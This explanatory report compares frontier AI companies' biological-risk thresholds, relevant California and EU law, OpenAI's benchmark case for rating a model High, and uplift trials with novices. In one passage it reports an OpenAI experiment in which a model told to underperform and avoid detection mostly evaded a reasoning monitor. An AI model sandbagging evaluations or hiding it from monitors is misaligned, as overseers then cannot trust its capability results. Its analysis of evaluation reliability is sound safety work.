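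Before Google releases a model that has reached a critical level for misuse, it must judge that its protections have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It bases this judgment partly on a safety case, a structured written argument that the model is safe enough for its intended use. Google doesn't require these protections for internal use or further development, but it does require adequate security against theft. These requirements are similar to OpenAI's at High, and reaching the critical level doesn't trigger an automatic halt.

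If other companies already offer similar models with few protections, Google may also conclude that its own release adds little danger. Anthropic accepts this argument too, but with more conditions. It must say so if its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, and its board and an independent trust must approve any decision in which the comparison with competitors plays a major part.

### Meta's "high" and "critical"

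Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 used the same terms as OpenAI, "high" and "critical". It started from catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the scenarios that could produce them. One outcome was the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill.

Meta rated a model high if it gave significant help towards one of these scenarios but did not enable anyone to carry it out. It would not release such a model until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. It rated a model critical if the model uniquely enabled someone to carry out a scenario and Meta could not control that risk in the planned release. In that case, Meta would stop development.

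Unlike OpenAI's current ratings, Meta's could fall once safeguards were in place. OpenAI could therefore rate a model High and Meta could rate the same model moderate, even if both companies sold it and agreed on how capable and safe it was. In this respect, Meta's scheme was closer to OpenAI's 2023 framework.

### Why ratings from two companies don't match

| Company and level | Who gets help | Threat or harm | Main duty |
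| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: High | Novices | A known biological or chemical threat | Security during development; misuse safeguards before external release |
| OpenAI: Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | A highly dangerous novel threat; if the model works alone, a regulated agent also counts | Safeguards during development; a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Anthropic: CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | A known type of weapon with catastrophic potential, made and deployed | ASL-3 protections |
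| Anthropic: CB-2 | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | A novel weapon with harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Protections at least as strong, over more uses |
| Google: Tracked Capability Level | Attackers with low to medium resources | Significant harm | Proportionate protections |
| Google: Critical Capability Level | Attackers with low to medium resources | Severe harm | A safety case and acceptable remaining risk before external release; security |
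| Meta (2025): high | Depends on the scenario | Significant progress towards a catastrophic scenario | No release until the risk is moderate |
| Meta (2025): critical | Depends on the scenario | A complete catastrophic scenario that Meta cannot control | Stop development |

"Critical" is the most misleading word in the table because Google and OpenAI use it for different levels of capability. A Gemini model that reached Google's Critical Capability Level could be sold with protections, much as OpenAI's High models are. A reader who assumed Google meant the same thing as OpenAI's Critical would think the model far more capable than Google had found it to be.

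Even OpenAI and Anthropic, whose levels look most alike, would classify some models differently. OpenAI would call a model Critical if it could run an automated laboratory and make an already regulated agent with no human help. Anthropic could still place that model below CB-2, because making a known agent doesn't require the rare expertise needed to develop a new one. A model that could help a novice create a biological threat but not deploy it would meet OpenAI's definition of High, which covers only creation. It might fall short of Anthropic's CB-1, which also includes deployment.

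The companies also compare their models with different baselines. For High, OpenAI uses the tools of 2021. For CB-2, Anthropic compares what a team could do with the new model to what it could do with the best AI models of 2023. Chatbots could already explain a good deal of science by then, so Anthropic's baseline is somewhat harder to improve on.

Evaluations also differ in whom they count as a non-expert, which threats they cover, how they score answers and what result counts as reaching the threshold. A company may assign a rating only because it can't rule that level out. When OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra High and Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as CB-1, both companies are saying that their model, without safeguards, might give novices dangerous help. The labels don't show which model would help novices more. Comparing them would require giving both models the same test under the same conditions.

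### What the law adds

California and the European Union regulate the same dangers without rating models High or Critical. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The dangers it lists include expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

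The California law lets each company set its own thresholds. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. If a company doesn't follow its framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. They must also define tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Meta said the same month that it would not sign the code, but the AI Act still applies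 to companies that don't sign.

OpenAI responded to both sets of rules with its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which serves as the published framework that California requires and as the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU code. For these purposes, severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, which are far lower figures than those in the Preparedness Framework.

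In biology, OpenAI's Tiers 2 and 3 reuse the definitions of High and Critical, even though the governance framework sets a much lower bar for severe harm. An attack that killed 60 people would count as severe harm under the framework, but a model that helped with it would reach Tier 2 only if it met the old definition of High.

The legal rules widened the list of dangers. Nuclear and radiological threats have returned to it, as has harmful manipulation, a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It says it still builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, partly because much of the knowledge needed to make a nuclear weapon is classified and nobody can fully study the problem in public.

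Anthropic also sets out its legal obligations in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Its voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, while the compliance document uses California's definition.

Keeping two documents affects which of OpenAI's promises a regulator can enforce. In the governance framework's section on safeguards, OpenAI says it won't deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risk unless it adds protections that reduce the risk enough. The Preparedness Framework contains a promise to halt development at Critical, but that section of the governance framework has no equivalent. OpenAI has named the governance framework as the one California's law requires, so the state would probably find it harder to penalize the company for breaking its promise to halt.

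## Why a model is treated as High: benchmarks and precaution

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra High in biology largely because of its scores on four written tests. No novice takes part in any of them, and nobody does an experiment. OpenAI gets from the tests to the rating in four steps:

1. Novices fail mainly because they lack laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and the ability to work out why an experiment went wrong.
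2. Questions about laboratory troubleshooting show whether a model could make up for this lack.
3. Astra beats most human experts on most of these tests.
4. OpenAI therefore can't rule out that Astra would give novices meaningful help, and treats the model as High.

The first step is OpenAI's working hypothesis, and the other three depend on it. For each test, the company uses an indicative threshold, a score that suggests, but does not prove, that a model may have reached the High level. Astra passed three of the four thresholds. OpenAI also considers experts' attempts to draw out dangerous answers, testing by outside groups and earlier laboratory studies with people, but it presents its conclusion about Astra as following from the three passes.

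All four tests are about biology, although the rating also covers chemistry. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses the results for the whole category. Readers can learn very little from these scores about how much Astra could help with a chemical threat.

### The four tests

The last column of the table gives the refusal-adjusted score, which counts each question that Astra refused as if it had answered correctly.

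| Test | Questions | Human comparison | Threshold | Astra's score | Refusal-adjusted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 virology experts | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

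The virology questions come from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), supplied by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. Each one describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. The test concentrates on methods with both good and harmful uses, but SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material.

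The 36 experts averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own field, in large part because they had to judge every statement in a question correctly to get credit. An expert who judges each of six statements correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get the whole question right only 26% of the time. With 90% accuracy on each statement, that rises to 53%. A modest advantage in knowledge can therefore double the score, so Astra's 56% against the experts' 22% doesn't mean it knows two and a half times as much virology.

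ProtocolQA is a set of multiple-choice questions from the research lab FutureHouse. Each question introduces a serious error into a common published protocol, describes the bad result and asks for a fix. OpenAI removed the answer choices from 108 of the questions, so the model has to write a short answer, which is harder and closer to what a person working in a lab would need.

For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write out procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to significantly change at least several steps. They wrote three questions about each of 52 protocols, using subtle or realistic mistakes. A model can't have memorised these procedures from the internet, so the benchmark is a better test of practical understanding than ProtocolQA.

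The tacit-knowledge test has 60 questions with four choices each. The questions cover all five stages into which OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific have never published them.

The thresholds aren't equally demanding. On three tests, OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, so a model has to beat about four in five of them. On the tacit-knowledge test, the threshold is the score you get by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. Pooling tends to cancel out individual mistakes, so this threshold is probably harder to reach than a single expert's score. The expert groups are also small. TroubleshootingBench used 12 scientists, so its 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, and a different dozen could have moved the threshold by several points. Astra passed it by 12 points before any adjustment, so the choice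 of scientists probably didn't affect the result.

Astra passed the test on unpublished protocols but failed the one on well-known protocols. The experts found the published protocols easier, which raised the threshold, but Astra also scored lower on them. OpenAI doesn't explain this. Troubleshooting doesn't seem to be a single ability that all four tests measure equally well.

### How refusals change the result

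OpenAI ran these tests on a version of Astra that refuses some dangerous requests. The tacit-knowledge test had by far the largest share of refusals, and its result depends on how one counts them.

Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, below the 80% threshold of 48. On another 16, it refused or gave a safe completion, a deliberately incomplete response. It got the other six wrong.

| How to count the 16 refusals | Calculation | Result | Above 80%? |
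| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As wrong answers | 38 of 60 | 63% | No |
| As correct answers (refusal-adjusted) | 54 of 60 | 90% | Yes |
| Leave them out (refusal-corrected) | 38 of 44 | 86% | Yes |

Astra would have reached the threshold if it had correctly answered ten of the 16 questions it refused. By guessing among the four choices, it would probably have got about four right, for a total of 42, below the threshold. If it had done as well on the refused questions as on the others, it would have got about 14 right, for a total of 52. The refused questions are probably the more sensitive ones, so its performance on the others isn't a reliable guide to how it would have done on them.

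OpenAI uses the 90% figure, which makes sense if the aim is to avoid missing a dangerous model. But because this method counts refusals as correct, safety training can raise a model's danger score. A model that refused all 60 questions would score 100% regardless of what it knew. Refusal-adjusted scores are therefore a poor way to compare models that refuse at different rates.

OpenAI had a helpful-only version of Astra and reported its scores on tests for the Critical level. Running that version on the 16 refused questions would largely settle whether Astra passes this test.

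How refusals are scored changes the result only on the tacit-knowledge test. Astra passes the virology test and TroubleshootingBench even if every refusal counts as wrong, and it fails ProtocolQA even if every refusal counts as correct. If refusals count as wrong, it passes only two of the four tests. OpenAI would probably still have rated it High, because it weighs the scores as evidence rather than counting passes.

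### What SecureBio found

SecureBio also tested a version of Astra before its release. OpenAI reports that the model scored 57.8% on the VCT, the highest result SecureBio had seen at the time. In OpenAI's own tests, the scores on the virology questions were 55.78% and 63.11%.

The figures differ partly because SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the calculation. OpenAI's two scores imply that Astra refused about 7% of the virology questions. Leaving those out of OpenAI's results gives about 60%, which narrows the gap with SecureBio's figure to two points. The remaining gap could easily come from small differences in the model version or in how each organisation ran the test.

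Refusal-corrected scores can mislead too, especially when a model refuses most of a test. A model that refused 90 out of 100 questions and got eight of the other ten right would have a refusal-corrected score of 80%, although it had shown that it could answer only eight questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, for example, had one of the highest refusal-corrected scores on SecureBio's test about human pathogens, but it had refused more than 90% of the questions. SecureBio put a warning sign beside that result on its chart.

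What counts as a refusal can also be unclear. When SecureBio gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a set of protein-design tasks, the model sometimes produced a refusal statement but continued working, and occasionally finished the task. On one task, it produced a refusal statement in every run and still earned marks. SecureBio's refusal-corrected score drops all of these runs, so it can understate the ability the model demonstrated.

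SecureBio's VCT results are still the best public record of how OpenAI's models have changed, because SecureBio has given the same questions to successive models. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, higher than every expert who had taken the test. It refused no questions, so its score needs no correction for refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% without Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Astra later scored 57.8%.

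These gains of two to four points per release support OpenAI's explanation that the large jumps in some of Astra's adjusted scores came mostly from extra refusals. Astra did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on other SecureBio tests. It scored 65.9% against Sol's 66.5% on the human pathogen test, and 61.6% against 67.6% on a test of very specialised biology.

### The results for GPT-6.2

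OpenAI kept the High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the VCT, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra and well above the expert baseline of 21.6%. It also did slightly better on the human pathogen test, but worse on molecular biology and on the very specialised questions.

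Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that scores on OpenAI's own tests for the High level "regressed slightly". He worried that the model might be sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose, though more because of a general concern about sandbagging than because of the scores.

There is some evidence that OpenAI wouldn't notice if a model deliberately underperformed on its tests. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed on purpose and hid it.

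OpenAI told the model to underperform in that experiment, so the result doesn't show that any model has done so on its own. But it does show that low scores are less reliable than high ones. A model can hide what it knows, but it can't answer hundreds of difficult questions correctly unless it knows the material or has seen the questions before. The possibility of sandbagging is therefore little reason to doubt a High rating, and matters more for the tests used to rule out a Critical one.

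### Saturated tests and multiple-choice questions

OpenAI thinks that two of the three tests Astra passed, the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, may be saturated. A test is saturated when the best models all score so close to its practical maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. This maximum can be well below 100% if some questions are ambiguous or have disputed answers, which may be why OpenAI worries about TroubleshootingBench at an adjusted score of 63%. The company had raised the same concern about both tests for GPT-5.6 and is considering retiring them. It was still using TroubleshootingBench on October 30, in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research.

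A saturated test can still be good evidence that a model has passed a threshold. But the tests can no longer show much about how far above the threshold a model is, or whether the next one is more dangerous. They are also unlikely to place a future model below High, unless it is much weaker or refuses less and OpenAI changes how it scores them.

Guessing is a more serious problem for some multiple-choice tests than for others. On the tacit-knowledge test, a model that knows nothing can get 25% by guessing, and one that can eliminate two wrong options can get 50%. Guessing hardly works on the VCT, because a question with four statements has 16 possible combinations of answers and one with ten has 1,024.

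A model might still exploit patterns in how people write true and false statements. SecureBio has made an updated version of the test, VCT-v2, that is more resistant to such shortcuts. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.7% on it, almost exactly its score on the original, and GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about the same on both. If the models had relied heavily on the shortcuts SecureBio removed, their scores should have fallen. The virology result is therefore the strongest of the three passes, since Astra also beat the threshold by a wide margin whichever way one counts refusals, and an outside group got a similar score.

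### Does answering questions mean helping people?

The High classification depends on how much a model helps a novice, but the tests compare the model with experts. None of them compares what a novice could do with Astra to what the same novice could do with the tools of 2021. A model could beat every virologist on the VCT and still give a novice little help if the novice couldn't follow its advice or lacked the manual skill to carry it out.

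The questions also spare the model some of the hardest work, because an expert has already noticed that something went wrong, picked out the relevant details and described them clearly. A novice might leave out the detail that matters, or not realise that an experiment has failed. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks on November 6, 2026, makes the related point that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations, which benchmarks built around images from scientific papers may miss. The new benchmark asks AI agents to interpret raw experimental data, which is more realistic, but it still doesn't involve a novice.

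OpenAI has also started to examine whether a model can carry out laboratory work itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test by Sequitur Research in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran a simulation of a several-week laboratory project with harmless organisms. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. OpenAI doesn't yet have an indicative threshold for this test. The test requires much more than answering questions, but it assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, where a novice would be unlikely to work.

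The tests could also underestimate how much a model would help. In a conversation, a model can ask for a missing detail, look at a photograph and correct its advice after a second failure, whereas a written test usually gives it one attempt. A model can also be useful to a beginner without being better than four out of five experts, as most people who teach laboratory skills to students are. So it isn't very reassuring that Astra fell short of a strong expert on ProtocolQA, where it still solved about 41% of the problems.

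People who can't get an experiment to work usually ask an experienced colleague, and the best argument for these tests is that they measure whether a model has the knowledge such a colleague would have. A model needs that knowledge to be much help with troubleshooting, but whether it helps also depends on how well the novice can describe the problem and act on the answer. High scores are therefore a good reason to suspect that a model is High, but they don't give much reason to be sure of it.

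The scores also don't measure what ordinary users can get from a model. Three SecureBio experts spent about 22 hours talking with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. OpenAI had turned off the external filter, but the models still often withheld practical details about biological weapons and offered only high-level ideas. SecureBio thought this would probably limit how much the models helped novices, even though one of these versions had outscored every expert on the VCT.

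### What a wrong rating would cost

Given this uncertainty, OpenAI treats the model as High, as it did with ChatGPT agent. The argument for doing this depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

If OpenAI treats Astra as High when it isn't, biologists with legitimate questions get refusals or have to apply for special access, some useful research takes longer, and OpenAI spends money on monitoring and security that it didn't need. The refusals and delays could be serious for a laboratory working on a vaccine. But OpenAI can loosen the restrictions as soon as it finds out that it was wrong.

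If Astra is High and OpenAI releases it without the safeguards, a novice might use it to make a weapon that kills thousands of people. OpenAI could withdraw the model afterwards, but it couldn't take back what someone had already learned from it or a copy stolen because the model was poorly secured.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability that the model is High, *C* the cost of unnecessary safeguards, and *L* the expected harm that necessary safeguards would have prevented. The safeguards are worth having if

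*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*). If *L* is nine times as large as *C*, a 10% chance that the model is High is enough. If *L* is 99 times as large, 1% is enough. OpenAI hasn't published any such numbers, and *L* is very hard to estimate because it has to include the chance that anyone would try, and how far the safeguards would stop them. Someone who thinks that attackers are extremely rare, or that the restrictions do great damage to medical research, could reasonably want stronger evidence before applying them.

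A mistaken High classification would have burdened OpenAI less for Astra than for ChatGPT agent, because OpenAI had by then been running High-level safeguards for more than a year and could build on them. This argument for caution is weaker at Critical, where a false alarm would be far more disruptive because the framework may require OpenAI to stop development.

Precaution makes the rating less informative, though. A model that OpenAI can't show to be below the threshold gets the same label as one that has plainly turned novices into competent virologists. OpenAI's wording also obscures this difference. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says it "determined" that the model reaches High in biology, and a little later says it is treating the model as High as a precaution. For the GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI again wrote that it had determined that they "meet" the threshold. A reader who sees only the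 summary would think that OpenAI had established more than it has.

OpenAI says that further wet-lab studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". They could do so even if Astra's scores stayed the same, because they would directly test the first two steps of the argument. If novices with access to the model did no better in a laboratory than novices without it, then either missing knowledge isn't what holds them back or the model can't supply it in a form they can use. If they did much better, OpenAI could stop calling the rating a precaution. To overturn the rating, a study would need enough participants to detect a difference that matters. It would also need to test a model about as capable as Astra, because a newer model might help novices even if an older one didn't.

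## What controlled trials show about help to novices

OpenAI's four benchmarks for the High level compare a model with experts, whereas an uplift trial compares the performance of people who have the model with that of people who don't. Such trials measure "AI effects on human performance relative to a status quo", according to a RAND-led paper quoted by Signature Science (2026), a contractor that designs them.

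In a well-designed trial, researchers assign people to the two groups at random, so that talent, motivation and background even out on average. The control group can use the ordinary internet, because the trial is meant to measure what the model adds to what a novice could find anyway. The researchers also define success before they see any results, ideally in a public registration. Otherwise they could measure ten outcomes and report only the best one.

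Recent trials also come close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline, because researchers block chatbots and AI search summaries for the control group.

### Effect sizes and confidence intervals

An effect size measures how much difference the model made. Suppose 100 novices work with a model and 100 work without it, and 20 of the first group and 10 of the second finish a task. The difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 2. Both are useful because a rise from 1% to 2% is also a ratio of 2 but means only one more success per hundred people.

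Part of any difference between the groups comes from luck. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers ran the same trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. In the example, the interval for the ratio runs from about 0.99 to 4.1. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, it would run from 1.6 to 2.5.

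A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. If the interval includes 1, researchers call the result "not statistically significant", which means they couldn't distinguish the effect from chance. They may still have missed a real effect, especially if the trial was small or few people succeeded.

### Trials of written plans

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 participants, the largest of its kind that the company knew of at the time. Fifty were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and the other 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. In a supervised session of up to five hours, everyone wrote answers to five research tasks about creating a biological threat. Specialists graded the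 answers without knowing who had used the model.

On ten-point scales, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects. It also said that it didn't know how large a gain would be dangerous.

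GPT-4 appeared to help experts more than students, but the gap could reflect a difference in refusals, since only the experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. A higher completeness score also may not mean that the writer knew more, because models tend to write long answers, while people searching the web don't always write down everything they find.

RAND had published a smaller study earlier that month. In it, 36 people in teams played attackers planning an operation, over a much longer period than in OpenAI's trial. Some teams had one of two language models, and others had only the internet. Scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, and neither difference was significant. The models often refused to help, so the results reflect what an ordinary user would get from them more than what they could provide without refusals.

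Anthropic's later planning trials found larger effects. In a 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4, people with the model scored about 2.5 times as high on a plan for acquiring biological weapons as people with only the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the help Anthropic measured contributed to its decision to release Opus 4 with stricter protections. They also note that earlier uplift trials often had only around 8 to 10 participants.

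A novice's plan can earn many points for correct details and still fail because one essential step is wrong. In an earlier Anthropic trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

Anthropic has since tested people with more training. In a trial for Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with PhDs scored 1.97 times as high on a planning task with the model as with the internet alone. In another, for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the average scores were 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without, but graders didn't consider even the best plans fully workable. These results matter more for the higher thresholds, which concern help to experts. Comparing the trials doesn't show how fast the models improved, because both the tasks and the participants changed.

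### Tasks on a computer

The largest measured benefit to novices comes from the trial by Zhang and colleagues, who work mostly at the data company Scale AI and at SecureBio. Participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and they worked on questions and problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The 95% interval is wide, from 2.63 to 6.87, but even its lower end is a large effect.

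The trial combined two groups. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, philosophy and political science answered multiple-choice and written questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, worked on longer problems. Most of them did only one problem, and they had up to 13 hours for the most demanding ones.

The ten people in the smaller group used AI on every other task. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in ability between participants, which matters when there are only ten. But AI use wasn't randomly assigned, and skills or habits picked up on a task with AI could carry over to the next task without it. Zhang and colleagues did randomly assign the 47 people with technical backgrounds.

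A ratio of 4.16 also depends on how badly the control group did. Many of the questions required people to pick every true statement and no false ones, so a novice without help would score very low. A rise from 5% to 21% gives roughly the same ratio as a rise from 20% to 83%, but one could rely on the novice's answers only in the second case.

Four of the task sets had expert scores for comparison, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have done better with more time.

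It is also unclear how much of the work the novices did themselves. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with the models' help, so some novices must have ignored good advice or failed to get it. A person who simply copies the model's answer will look highly capable on such a task. That score is a reasonable measure of danger if the dangerous work can also be done by copying an answer, but much of biology can't be done that way.

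In 2025, the participants used commercial models with their usual safeguards, and 89.6% reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. They mostly used models that developers had not yet put under the stricter biological protections. Only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which was released halfway through the trial.

### Hands-on work

Few researchers have tested novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees who had never done wet-lab work attempted a basic procedure with a common laboratory bacterium. Some could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. The group with AI tended to do better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

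A trial with ten people can detect only a very large effect. Suppose four out of five people with AI had succeeded, and one out of five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

 

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results of a controlled trial with 153 participants, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject, so many fitted OpenAI's definition of a novice.

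Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence simulating the laboratory work of producing a virus, without using a dangerous one. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

A statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the safety filters that normally check for dangerous content. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

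The team registered its main outcome in advance, which was how many people in each group would finish all three core tasks. It loosened the criterion for one task after the sessions had ended but before it learned which participants had used AI, so it couldn't have chosen a criterion to favour either group.

The main outcome was finishing the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the difference was far from significant.

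### Four finishers against five

The interval from 0.24 to 2.62 is consistent with the model cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it. It is this wide because only nine people finished. If one more person with AI had succeeded and one fewer without it, the ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79, and the group with AI would have been ahead.

A trial of this size could miss a real benefit. If the true chance of finishing were 4% without AI and 9% with it, AI would more than double a novice's chances, and the expected result would be about three finishers without AI and seven with it. The actual result was five without AI and four with it. If the true chances were 4% and 9%, the group with AI would still come out behind in about 7% of such trials, which is unlikely, but not unlikely enough to rule out a benefit this large.

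The trial would also have needed a very large difference to reach significance at the usual 5% level. Five people in the control group finished, so on the test that Hong and colleagues used, at least 13 people with AI would have had to finish, which is more than two and a half times the control group's rate.

Hong and colleagues planned their trial to have 90% statistical power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a real effect of the size they expected. They assumed that 18.8% of people would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer did, including only 6.6% of the control group. At that control-group rate, they estimated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of finishing, which would raise the success rate to about 12%.

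Other people had also expected more participants to finish. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results came out. Hong and colleagues quote forecasts from this companion study that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it.

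The forecast ratio of 2.25 is inside the trial's interval, so the trial didn't refute the forecasters' view that AI would roughly double a novice's chances. But it is strong evidence against their forecast that AI would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points. Based on the nine finishers, the difference between the groups is calculated to be between about 10 points in favour of the internet and 7 points in favour of AI.

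A gain of up to 7 percentage points would mean at most seven extra successes among 100 novices who had a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks to work in it. Whether that is reassuring depends on how many people would try.

### Partial progress

More people completed parts of the work than all of it, and the group with AI usually did better on these parts. On the task of growing cells and keeping them alive, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, and that difference was significant.

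Results for participants who stay to the end need some caution, because dropping out can undo the balance that random assignment creates. In this trial, similar numbers fell below the attendance threshold in each group, 13 with AI and 12 without, so the bias is probably small. But Hong and colleagues also compared the groups on several other tasks, and each additional comparison raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck.

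The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The group with AI had a higher completion rate than the group without it on 21 of them, and people with AI succeeded at the cell task about six days sooner. This suggests that the models helped novices start and get further, even though they didn't help more of them finish. An eight-week limit could hide such a benefit if some people with AI were close to finishing when time ran out.

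Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between participants. The model gave a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all. They concluded that the average benefit was probably modest and unlikely to exceed a factor of 2.6.

This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but it is weaker evidence than the main outcome would have been if more people had finished. The team chose the analysis after seeing how few had succeeded, and the estimate assumes that the five tasks are similar enough for results on one to help estimate the effect on the others. It is also an average, so AI could have helped much more with one task than with another.

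Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to AI models came to see them as less helpful, while those without access increasingly thought the models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. A photograph would often have been the easiest way to show a model what had gone wrong. Those who used the models more did not do significantly better on the cell task, but people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which could have hidden a benefit from using AI more.

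### A second look at the transcripts

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a new analysis of the trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026). They examined participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, focusing on a task in which people had to choose the right materials and method before any hands-on work. Participants could make both choices at a computer.

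In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the correct materials, but only 12 completed the task. The notebooks showed that many had asked for several sets of materials, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. The gap between the two figures therefore overstated how many had failed at the bench.

| Stage of the task | People in the AI group |
| --- | --- |
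| Started the trial | 77 |
| Asked for any materials | 60 |
| Used the correct materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Only 29 people therefore had a chance of succeeding at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) did. Those 12 were 21% of the original 56. Rodriguez and colleagues traced part of the trouble to the models, which often gave wrong advice about these choices.

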